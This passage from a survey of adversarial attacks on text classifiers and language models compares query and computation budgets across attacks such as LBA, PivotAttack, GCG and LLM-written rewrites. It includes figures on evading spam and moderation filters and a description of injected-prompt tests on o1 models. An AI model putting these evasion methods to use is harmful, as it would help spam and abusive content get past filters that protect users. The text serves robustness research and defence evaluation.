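In 2022, two teams applied this approach under explicit query limits. Ye, Miao and colleagues observed in *TextHoaxer* that earlier label-only attacks assumed unlimited queries and used many to maintain a large group of candidate texts. Their attack instead improves a single candidate. They described 1,000 queries as a relatively tight budget and also tested 100, 400 and 700. As the budget rose, the finished texts contained fewer changed words.

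TextHacker learns which words matter while it repairs the text. If it alters a word and the model returns to the right label, the earlier substitute was probably important, so the program tries to keep it. With 2,000 queries per review, TextHacker fooled BERT on 81.5% of long film reviews, compared with 50.9% for a genetic algorithm and 60.3% for a particle swarm. Both of those methods could see confidence scores, so an inefficient search can apparently cancel out that advantage.

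### LBA and budgets from 50 queries

Guo and colleagues lowered the limits much further. They set three budgets for each dataset, based on the average number of queries that TextFooler, a ranking attack, needs when it has access to confidence scores.

| Dataset | Average words | TextFooler's average queries | Tiny budget | Tight budget | Moderate budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 110 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
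| News stories | 43 | 255 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 406 | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Long film reviews | 215 | 733 | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |

These budgets are useful for comparing attacks, but they are based on the number of queries another attack needs, not on the limits of any real service. A service is unlikely to allow more queries for a longer text.

LBA is a label-only attack. Like earlier ones, it first replaces random words with synonyms until the model gives a wrong label, then restores some of the original words. Guo and colleagues argue that earlier attacks waste queries in the next stage because they settle one word at a time and never reconsider it. The best combination of changes may include replacing a word that the attack has already restored.

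LBA instead moves at random among combinations. At each step it picks one of the positions changed at the start, including any it has altered since, and puts in a random synonym. Before it spends a query on the new version x′, it compares that version with the current one, x*, by calculating

α = min(1, [π(x′) × g(x* | x′)] / [π(x*) × g(x′ | x*)])

Here π is a score for how promising a version is, and g adjusts for how the change affects similarity in meaning to the original text. The program draws a random number and sends the new version to the target only if α exceeds it. Suppose the new version is half as promising as the current one, the two g terms are equal, and the random number lies between 0 and 1. The program would then try the new version half the time. This lets it pass through mediocre versions on the way to better ones.

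The score π is the product of two parts. The first is higher for positions where changes have often produced a wrong label, and is about seven times as high after three wrong labels as after one. The second measures quality, with weights of 50% for changing fewer words, 25% for similar meaning, 15% for grammar and 10% for fluency. The attacker can calculate both without querying the target, so LBA saves queries partly by doing more processing of its own.

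Both parts of the score help LBA change fewer words. On short film reviews, it changed 14.0% of the words with the full score, 16.6% with quality alone and 19.6% with the record of wrong labels alone.

Guo and colleagues used 500 texts from each dataset to attack BERT, two older and smaller networks (WordCNN and WordLSTM), and three chat models (Llama 2, Vicuna and a version of GPT-4o). The next table gives results against BERT. All the label-only attacks used the same starting procedure, so they had the same success rate and differed only in how well they repaired the text. The last four columns give the share of words changed by LBA and by the best of four other label-only attacks.

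| Dataset | Success rate, tiny budget | LBA, tiny | Best other, tiny | LBA, moderate | Best other, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% | 12.1% | 14.4% |
| News stories | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% | 12.7% | 14.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% | 6.6% | 11.3% |
| Long film reviews | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1% | 3.7% | 8.8% |

On every dataset, LBA changed fewer words at the tiny budget than any rival did at the moderate one. Here, a better search method helped more than doubling or tripling the number of queries. Extra queries helped the rivals a lot but LBA only a little, so a test with a generous budget would understate the differences between the attacks.

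GPT-4o was harder to fool. At the tiny budget, the attacks succeeded on 71.7% of short film reviews and 50.7% of Yelp reviews. LBA also had to change about a fifth of the words in each.

Changing that many words can alter what a review says. In one example, LBA turned a restaurant's "top notch" service into "top buttocks", and Llama 2 relabelled the review from positive to negative. Ten volunteers read reviews that the label-only attacks had altered to fool BERT at the tight budget. They gave the original label to 90.6% of LBA's long film reviews but only 70.4% of its short ones, and to even fewer of the other attacks' short reviews. By comparison, GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the unaltered short reviews correctly. So perhaps a fifth or more of the apparent successes on short reviews would mislead a person too.

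### Which attack is stronger depends on the budget

Guo and colleagues also ran two attacks with access to confidence scores, TextFooler and TextBugger. This section otherwise focuses on word-level attacks, but TextBugger uses misspellings as well as synonyms. The table shows success rates on short film reviews against WordCNN, a small convolutional network.

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 150 queries |
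|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 42.5% | 75.2% | 78.4% |
| TextFooler | 26.2% | 74.7% | 96.1% |
| Label-only attacks | 95.1% | 97.0% | 98.1% |

At 50 queries, TextBugger is well ahead of TextFooler. At 100 they are practically equal, and at 150 TextFooler leads by almost 18 points. A paper that tested only one of these budgets could therefore report that TextBugger is stronger, that TextFooler is stronger, or that the two are about equal. TextBugger probably tries fewer options for each word, which lets it reach more words early on but leaves it with less to try later.

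The reversal also appears against BERT on the same reviews, where TextBugger leads by 19 points at 50 queries and trails by 10 at 150. On long film reviews, TextBugger stays slightly ahead at all three budgets against both models. A tester therefore needs to plot success against the number of queries for each target model and type of text, as Biggio and colleagues drew curves against the number of changed words.

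Surprisingly, the attackers in the bottom row, who have the least information, succeed most often, because they make more changes at the start. Replacing many words at random quickly produces a wrong label, while TextFooler and TextBugger start from the original text and change one word at a time. At 50 queries, the older label-only attacks changed between 19% and 25% of the words, compared with about 12% for the two attacks that used scores. LBA reduced the label-only figure to 13.3%. The averages for TextFooler and TextBugger cover only the reviews they successfully disguised, which are probably the easier ones, so the comparison may understate LBA's advantage in efficiency.

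#### One attack, two very different success rates

A limit on changed words can reverse this pattern. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) ran some of the same label-only attacks on BERT, with short film reviews from the same collection and the same budget of 100 queries. Each cell gives the success rate, then the share of words changed.

| Attack | Guo and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
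|---|---|---|
| LeapAttack | 93.6%, 17.0% | 37.6%, 5.0% |
| TextHoaxer | 93.6%, 16.9% | 37.0%, 4.9% |

The two teams used different samples of reviews and perhaps different copies of BERT, but those differences could hardly explain a gap of 56 points. The most likely reason is that Liang's group accepted only texts with few changed words. If so, whether LeapAttack succeeds on most reviews or a minority with 100 queries depends on how many words it is allowed to change.

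### A word limit tied to the queries left

PivotAttack, a label-only attack by Liang and colleagues, starts from the original text and looks for a small set of words that, if left in place, rarely let the label change, whatever happens to the rest of the text. It then attacks those words. In a review containing the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", it first picked "great", then added "character" because "great" alone did not keep the label stable enough.

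To test a set, the program keeps those words, changes others at random and checks whether the label stays the same. Each check uses a query, so the program focuses on the sets it is least sure how to rank. It may use up to 80% of its query budget on this search, and it uses the rest to try synonyms. It also stops early on texts whose label seems very unlikely to change.

The limit on changed words depends on the remaining queries. If B is the number of queries left and L is the number of words in the text, the largest share of words the attack may change is

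h = min(h_max, h_base + B/L)

Liang and colleagues set the base share to 10%. Suppose the maximum is 30% and the text has 20 words. The program may change up to six words with four or more queries left, four words with two left, and two words with none left. For a 150-word review, the limit starts to fall when 30 queries remain, so it stays at its maximum for most of the attack.

PivotAttack adds changes as it goes along. A loose limit does no harm early on, when the attack has changed almost nothing, and a strict limit near the end rejects texts that have accumulated too many changes. In the other studies, by contrast, an attacker with more queries ends up changing fewer words.

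Liang and colleagues compared the rule with a fixed limit of 10% by attacking WordLSTM with 100 queries per text. The fixed limit lowered the success rate from 16.8% to 14.4% on Yelp reviews and from 50.6% to 47.2% on short film reviews. The average share of changed words stayed at 1.4% on Yelp and fell only from 5.1% to 4.8% on film reviews, so the flexible limit apparently matters for a small number of texts that need a few more changes than usual.

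The formula links the perturbation budget to the query budget, but it describes how a program manages its search. It gives no reason to think that readers will tolerate more changed words when the attacker has more queries. A defender who wants a realistic limit on changed words still has to base it on what readers will tolerate or on the attacker's purpose.

Under the 100-query limit, PivotAttack fooled BERT on 47.5% of short film reviews but only 9.7% of Yelp reviews. Part of the difference probably comes from giving every text the same budget. A hundred queries is more than five per word for an 18-word film review but less than one per word for a 133-word Yelp review. Guo and colleagues avoid this by raising the budget with text length, which makes results easier to compare across datasets but assumes that the service allows more queries.

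Training a model for its task also made it harder to attack. PivotAttack succeeded on 44.1% of short film reviews against a small Qwen 2.5 model that had only been given instructions, and on 32.1% after the researchers trained the model on labelled reviews. On Yelp reviews, the attack's success rate fell from 16.1% to 3.9%.

### Can a service notice the search?

Many of these papers justify small budgets by the risk of detection, but the evidence for that risk is limited. Lv and colleagues say that monitoring systems can easily catch an attacker who sends many queries, but they do not measure how often this happens. Guo and colleagues mention the danger of sending many similar texts but do not test it either. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences, which is better evidence that large platforms look for high-volume activity, but they do not report how many similar texts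 a person can send before the platform reacts.

In principle, the attacks should be easy to recognise. To rank the words of a 200-word review by deletion, an attacker sends 200 copies, each missing a different word. A service could compare each new text with the sender's recent ones and flag long runs that differ by a word or two. But someone who revises a draft and checks it after every change also sends many similar texts, so the service would have to accept some false alarms. The attacker could spread the queries over several accounts or mix them with ordinary texts, which takes more time and money.

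Even a weak monitor would give attackers a reason to prefer small query budgets. Suppose each query has a 1% chance of getting the attacker blocked, independently of the others. The attacker then has about a 61% chance of completing 50 queries, 22% of completing 150, and less than one in 20,000 of completing 1,000. In the test against WordCNN, this attacker might do better with TextBugger and 50 queries than with TextFooler and 150, although TextFooler succeeds more than twice as often without a monitor.

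A limit on the rate of queries has a milder effect. If a service allows 100 queries a day, an attack that needs 1,000 takes ten days. That would stop someone trying to get an insult into a live conversation, but perhaps not a spammer preparing a campaign. The query budget for a realistic test should therefore state a time period as well as a number of queries.

### Preparing the attack on another model

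All of these defences rely on the attacker having to query the target while searching for adversarial text. An attacker can instead search on another model and send the target only the finished text, as the tests on translation services and spam filters showed.

Results for synonyms are more mixed. Maheshwary and colleagues altered long film reviews to fool BERT and then tested an older network on them, and its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 72.9%. When the reviews were altered to fool the older network instead, BERT's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 67.7%. Both models still classified most of the reviews correctly, so an attacker with only one attempt would usually fail.

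Chauhan and colleagues designed their attack for this situation. They trained their own language model on fewer than 10,000 examples from each dataset and used it to find the most important words. Their program then tried 600 random combinations of synonyms, changing up to three words, and kept at most 20 fluent versions with a similar meaning, all without querying the target.

The results were strongest on a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. BERT's accuracy was 82.7% on the original texts and averaged 61.6% on the prepared versions, so submitting a single version of each text lowered accuracy by an average of 21 points. If the attacker could submit all 20 versions and needed only one to work, accuracy fell to 26.0%. TextFooler, limited to the same budget, lowered it to 56.1% by that measure. The same prepared texts lowered the accuracy of XLNet, another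 language model, by about as much.

On three other tasks, a single prepared version lowered BERT's accuracy by only five to seven points. The attacker also needs examples similar to the target's training data, which may be hard to get for a private moderation system. Some substitutions are also poor. In one sentence about American football, the program replaced "leading rusher" with "leading shredder" and "receptions" with "receipts", so a model that changed its answer was arguably right.

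A low query limit is much less reassuring if the attacker can prepare altered texts in advance. With a limit of 20 queries per text, TextFooler would use all its queries ranking the words of a 20-word review, but an attacker with 20 prepared versions could try them all.

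## Attackers with more or less computation

An attacker who has a copy of the target model can test altered texts on it without sending them to the company that runs the original. The company therefore cannot block the attacker or charge for the attempts. The attacker's computation budget limits how many texts they can try.

An attacker does not need expensive hardware. Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024), in *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, attacked five film-review classifiers, including BERT and RoBERTa, on one workstation graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The classifiers, reviews and attacks were all free to download. The table gives the range over the five models.

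| Attack | Success rate | Average words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words suggested by another copy of BERT | 80–100% | 2.4–3.1 | 85–135 |
| Misspellings | 50–90% | 1.6–1.8 | 339–381 |
| Words from a fixed list | 10–40% | 1.1–1.2 | about 2 |

Vitorino and colleagues doubt that an attacker could send hundreds of similar queries to a real service, so they suggest that the fixed list may be more practical. But an attacker who runs the same model on their own computer can make 381 queries by running a small program 381 times. Every success rate in the study is a multiple of ten, so the sample was probably very small.

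Attackers who cannot get the target model can search on a substitute. In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked a detector of AI-written text. Their attack succeeded 96.58% of the time with an average of 63 queries to the detector, and 69.11% of the time when they searched only on a substitute. The attack in *SEP-Attack* (2026) also prepares texts on other models. Against the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, it succeeded on 65.0% of Yelp reviews and 38.7% of news stories. Computation on substitute models can apparently replace many queries to the target, but a few queries still raise the success rate considerably.

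### Small, medium and large searches

*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) compared nine attacks at low, medium and high budgets. The budget depends mostly on how many versions of a text the program follows at once and how many substitutes it considers for each word. The researchers counted queries. Each query runs the target model once, so the count also roughly measures computation for an attacker who has a copy of the model.

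All nine attacks had to pass the same automatic checks on meaning and grammar. Each cell in the last two columns gives the success rate, then the average number of queries.

| Budget | Search | Source of substitutes | Film reviews | Financial news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Beam of 2, 5 substitutes | Language model | 39.6%, 42 | 39.0%, 58 |
| Low | Word ranking, 50 substitutes | Similar words | 67.7%, 52 | 50.9%, 72 |
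| Low | Word ranking, 50 substitutes | Language model | 65.2%, 53 | 60.4%, 76 |
| Medium | Beam of 5, 25 substitutes | Language model | 69.4%, 282 | 69.2%, 290 |
| Medium | Beam of 5, 25 substitutes | Similar words | 79.4%, 327 | 64.8%, 498 |
| Medium | Population of 60, 25 substitutes | Language model | 69.1%, 425 | 69.2%, 463 |
| High | Beam of 10, 50 substitutes | Language model | 77.2%, 790 | 75.5%, 697 |
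| High | Population of 60, 50 substitutes | Similar words | 86.9%, 512 | 76.1%, 860 |
| High | Beam of 5, 25 substitutes, may also add and delete words | Language model | 93.9%, 976 | 91.2%, 1,331 |

On film reviews, average success rises from 57.5% in the low tier to 72.6% in the medium tier and 86.0% in the high tier. But the tiers differ in more than computation. Three of the attacks use a beam search and replace words with suggestions from a language model, so they differ only in the size of the search. Their success rates on film reviews, from the smallest search to the largest, are 39.6%, 69.4% and 77.2%. The middle search gains about 30 points over the smallest with 240 extra queries, and the largest gains about eight more points with another 508 queries.

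The most successful attack follows only five versions of the text and considers 25 substitutes, the same settings as one of the medium-tier attacks. It does better because it may also add and delete words, so its gain comes from looser rules rather than a broader search. Yoo and colleagues warned against confusing these two sources of improvement.

A high success rate can also be misleading. Three of the researchers checked altered versions of 41 financial news sentences without knowing which method had produced each one, and found that only 50% of those from the most successful attack kept their original sentiment. If that share holds generally, the attack really misled the model on fewer than half of the texts, despite its 91.2% success rate.

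#### Paying for the search in advance

The same researchers trained a language model to write adversarial paraphrases. They rewarded it when a paraphrase lowered the target's confidence in the right answer and passed the checks. Training took between 4 and 64 hours on one graphics processor. The trained model then wrote 48 paraphrases of each new text, and at least one succeeded for 85.5% of film reviews and 88.1% of financial news sentences. On average, about 20 of the 48 succeeded for each film review.

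This attack needs more than those 48 queries, because training also uses the target model's scores. On the film reviews, a full training run could take up to about 16 million queries. A service probably wouldn't allow that many, but an attacker with a copy of the model would need only a few days of processing. If the attacker then used the generator on 100,000 texts, the training time would average at most about two seconds per text.

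### Measuring attack and defence in the same units

Queries are a poor unit for comparing models of different sizes, because one run of a large model can take a thousand times as much processing as one run of a small model. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, counted arithmetic operations instead. For a model with N parameters and a text of D tokens, they used these standard estimates:

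- running the model takes about 2ND operations
- calculating a gradient afterwards takes about 4ND more
- training on the text takes about 6ND

The researchers tested ten Pythia models, ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. They trained the models to detect spam, judge film reviews, choose the more helpful or the more harmless of two chatbot replies, compare passwords, and compare the lengths of two words.

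Each attack adds a short string of tokens to the text without changing the rest. The simplest tries random strings of ten tokens until one works. GCG, a white-box attack, uses gradients to find promising replacements for its ten tokens, much as HotFlip does for letters, then tests them and keeps the best. BEAST doesn't need access to the model's internals and builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time with a beam search. The added strings look like gibberish. In one email about a failed schedule, the string at the end included "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched". A reader would notice this but could still read the email.

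The string for each attack has a fixed length, so an attacker with a thousand times as much computation as another changes no more of the text. A limit on edits would therefore not reflect the difference in their resources.

#### What a unit of computation buys

Howe and colleagues express the attacker's computation as a fraction of the computation used in the model's original training. Each Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took 6 × N × 300 billion operations, where N is the model's number of parameters. One round of GCG runs the model on about 128 candidates and calculates one gradient. For a 200-token email, this takes roughly 52,400 × N operations, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the original training computation. N cancels out, so a given number of rounds uses the same fraction for every Pythia model.

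About 34 rounds use a millionth of the computation of the original training. On a processor that performs 100 trillion operations a second, they take about a seventh of a second for the smallest model and three and a half minutes for the largest.

Success rose smoothly as the attacker spent more. If ρ is the success rate and κ is the computation, the researchers' curves roughly follow

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a × log₁₀(κ) + b

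Here ρ/(1 − ρ) is the odds of success, and b sets the starting point. The slope a determines how much the attacker gains by using more computation. If a is 1, doubling the computation doubles the odds, but if a is 0.5, the attacker needs four times as much to double them. The next table applies the formula to an attack that starts with a 10% success rate, using two slopes that were chosen for illustration and not measured.

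| Computation | Success rate if a = 1 | Success rate if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10% | 10% |
| 4 units | 31% | 18% |
| 16 units | 64% | 31% |
| 64 units | 88% | 47% |

No particular amount of computation on a curve like this separates safe from unsafe. If a tester stops at one unit and reports 90% robust accuracy on these texts, that result applies only to an attacker who also stops there. An attacker who runs the program for an hour instead of a minute may succeed far more often.

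#### Larger models

Larger models were not reliably more robust. With ten rounds of GCG, the attacker fooled the smallest Pythia model on nearly all film reviews and the largest on fewer than 20%. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word-length task. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size seemed to help on film reviews and in choosing harmless replies, but not on spam.

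Larger models take more computation to attack because each run requires more operations. This protects a large model only if the attacker is short of computation, and the defender also has to use more computation for every run.

### Training the defender on attacks

Howe and colleagues then trained the models on attacked texts, a method called adversarial training. In each round, they attacked 200 new texts, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples from the pool and the ordinary data. They gradually strengthened the attack from 8 to 64 iterations of GCG, since weak attacks soon stopped working.

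On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved. On spam, an attack that used a millionth of the original training computation succeeded about half the time against Pythia models that had no adversarial training. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original training computation, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

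By these figures, the defender used only as much computation as an attacker needs for ten emails. The defender's training also protects against attacks on every later email, while this attacker must repeat the computation for each new one. Each attack takes a millionth of the computation originally used to train the model, so a spammer who attacked a million different emails separately would use as much as that original training. In practice, the spammer would more likely send one successful email a million times.

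Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation, because each round cost more.

#### Who gains when both sides spend more?

The researchers worked out how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. For every model size they studied, doubling the defender's training increased the computation the attacker needed, but less than doubled it. So if both sides double their computation and the model stays the same size, the attacker gains.

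The researchers also found that, for the same amount of defensive computation, an attacker needs more computation against a larger model. They conclude that attackers have the advantage at every model size they tested, but that defenders might eventually gain it if this trend continues as models grow.

The conclusion about current sizes is better supported than the forecast, which extends a trend from models with at most 12 billion parameters. Both depend on the attacker using the kind of attack that the defender trained for. Training on GCG protected models against BEAST and against longer GCG searches. When the attacker moved the added string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their protection, while some smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the attacker put the string at the beginning, training did not reliably protect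 any model. An attacker can move the string without better hardware, although searching for one at the beginning took more computation.

The defender could improve too. The researchers point out that GCG takes a lot of computation to produce training examples, and that more efficient methods might change the balance between attacker and defender. Li and colleagues found that as they let the simulated attacker make more queries during training, the success rate of a separate paraphrasing attack on their detector fell from 10.80% to 3.45%, but training took longer and used more computation.

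#### When the test attack is too small

A defence can look much stronger than it is if the tester uses too little computation to attack it. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked models that rank passages for a search engine. The attacker takes an irrelevant passage and inserts, deletes or swaps characters and words until the model ranks it first. The researchers compared an ordinary model with one trained on such edits.

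| Search | Success against the ordinary model | Success against the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 128 steps, 8 versions at once, 8 variants of each | 72.16% | 9.28% |
| 512 steps, 16 versions at once, 16 variants of each | 99.66% | 78.01% |

The smaller search tests up to 8,192 candidates and the larger one up to 131,072, or 16 times as many. A tester who ran only the smaller search would conclude that training had nearly solved the problem.

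The larger search also allows four times as many steps, and each step can add another edit. Attacks on the trained model took an average of 263 steps, so many of them probably needed more edits than the smaller search allowed. The experiment therefore raised the computation and perturbation budgets together, and cannot show how much each contributed. To separate their effects, a tester would have to keep the maximum number of edits fixed while widening the search, as Howe and colleagues in effect did by fixing the length of the added string.

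Training still helped at the larger budget because it made the attacker take more steps. The success rate stops being informative once nearly every attack succeeds, so Tamber and colleagues also report the number of steps.

### Giving the defending model more time to answer

A defender can also use more computation by letting a reasoning model work on a problem for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on two OpenAI models from 2024, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*.

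In one set of tests, researchers gave models arithmetic and other math problems and told them to ignore a marked part of the prompt. The attacker could write anything in that part and tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. The researchers varied both the attacker's resources, such as the length of the inserted text or the number of attempts, and the amount of reasoning the models did. They plotted the attacker's success rate for each combination, which shows how much extra reasoning it takes to offset a stronger attacker.

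In many of these tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although nobody had trained the models against them. The rate sometimes rose at first, perhaps because a model needs some reasoning to do what the attacker wants. These attackers added text to mislead the model rather than disguising words, so the results are only indirect evidence about misspelled spam.

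Attackers can adapt to this defence. Zaremba and colleagues also tested an attack that tries to make the model reason less. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, but makes them less robust if the attacker can see the reasoning steps. A service that shows users its model's full reasoning might make itself easier to attack by having the model reason longer.

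Extra reasoning may also help the least robust models least. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) found in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that, in tests on altered images, it mainly helped models already trained on attacked images. It helped less robust models only when the attacker had a small perturbation budget. If the same is true of text, a defender would need to train a model on adversarial examples before longer reasoning became worthwhile.

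Adversarial training is a single expense until the model needs updating, but a service pays for extra reasoning on every message. If a hundred of a million daily messages were attacks, nearly all the extra computation would go to messages that nobody had altered.

### Language models that write the altered text

Most of the attackers so far follow a fixed procedure for changing words or characters. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, used language models instead. In their more complex method, one model explains why the target classified a text as it did, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth checks that the meaning has not changed much. If the rewrite fails, the process repeats, for up to eight rounds. In a simpler version, one model does most of this.

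These attacks send the target only one new version of the text per round, so they need very few queries. They rely instead on the attacker's own computation, which here means paying for a commercial model. With GPT-4o as both attacker and target, the elaborate method cost an average of 7 cents per text and the simpler one 1.5 cents. Dividing these costs by the success rates on two spam collections gives an approximate cost per success.

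| Spam collection | Method | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | Elaborate | 51.5% | 14 cents |
| Text messages | Simple | 25.3% | 6 cents |
| Second collection | Elaborate | 47.4% | 15 cents |
| Second collection | Simple | 44.1% | 3 cents |

The costs per text are averages over several tasks, and spam may have cost more because it was harder to disguise than hate speech or toxic comments. But even a few times the average would be trivial for a spammer sending one message to thousands of people.

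The elaborate method takes over twice as much computation per success as the simple method on text messages, and more than four times as much on the second collection. A spammer who wants one particular message to get through might still prefer it, but one with many interchangeable messages would do better to use the simple method and discard the failures.

An older attack that uses a language model to generate typos, synonyms and simple paraphrases succeeded on at most 1% of the spam. GPT-4o was much easier to fool with a rewrite aimed at its reasons for flagging the message than with small, unguided changes. Such a rewrite might change dozens of characters, so a strict limit on edits would exclude it.

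Sultana and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether each rewrite kept the original meaning, and its judgments were not always reliable. When they used Llama 3 instead of GPT-4o, the simple method succeeded on about three quarters of the spam. But many of the rewrites were much shorter and contained only fragments of the original. Llama had rated them as similar, though some may no longer have worked as advertisements.

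Stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, both as writers and as targets, so the cost per success today could be higher or lower.

### When computation gets cheaper

Counting operations has one clear advantage over counting edits, because a longer search uses more computation, which the attacker has to pay for. But the price of computation can change. Suppose an attacker can spend one dollar per text, which gives a 10% success rate on the curve with a slope of 1. If computation becomes ten times cheaper, the same dollar buys ten times as many operations and raises the success rate to about 53%. A computation budget chosen to represent an attacker with one dollar per text would then represent one with ten cents.

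The defender can buy cheaper computation too, but if both sides use ten times as much and the model stays the same size, Howe and colleagues' results suggest that the attacker comes out ahead. To keep up, the defender would have to use some of the extra computation for a larger model or a better training method. A spammer can also start a longer search the day prices fall, while a company has to retrain its filter, test it and put it into service.

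Shared software further weakens the link between computation and resources, because an attacker without the skill or time to write an efficient attack can run someone else's. Li and colleagues' attack needed 63 queries, while the rivals they tested needed at least 284. Once researchers publish such a program, an attacker can download it and run several times as many attacks on the same hardware. The paraphrase generator took up to 64 hours to train, but if its first user shared it, a second could use it with almost none of that work.

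A cap on operations is therefore most informative about attackers who use the same program at about the same time. To represent a spammer with a certain amount of money, a tester could calculate what that money buys at current prices with the best available tools, then repeat the calculation when prices or tools change. The number of operations is still worth recording, because later researchers can convert it into money at the prices of their time.

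The total cost also depends on how many different texts the attacker needs. Disguising one text message costs 6 to 14 cents per success, so giving each of a million recipients a separately disguised message would cost roughly $60,000 to $140,000. A filter that quickly learns to recognise repeated messages could force a spammer to disguise more of them separately.
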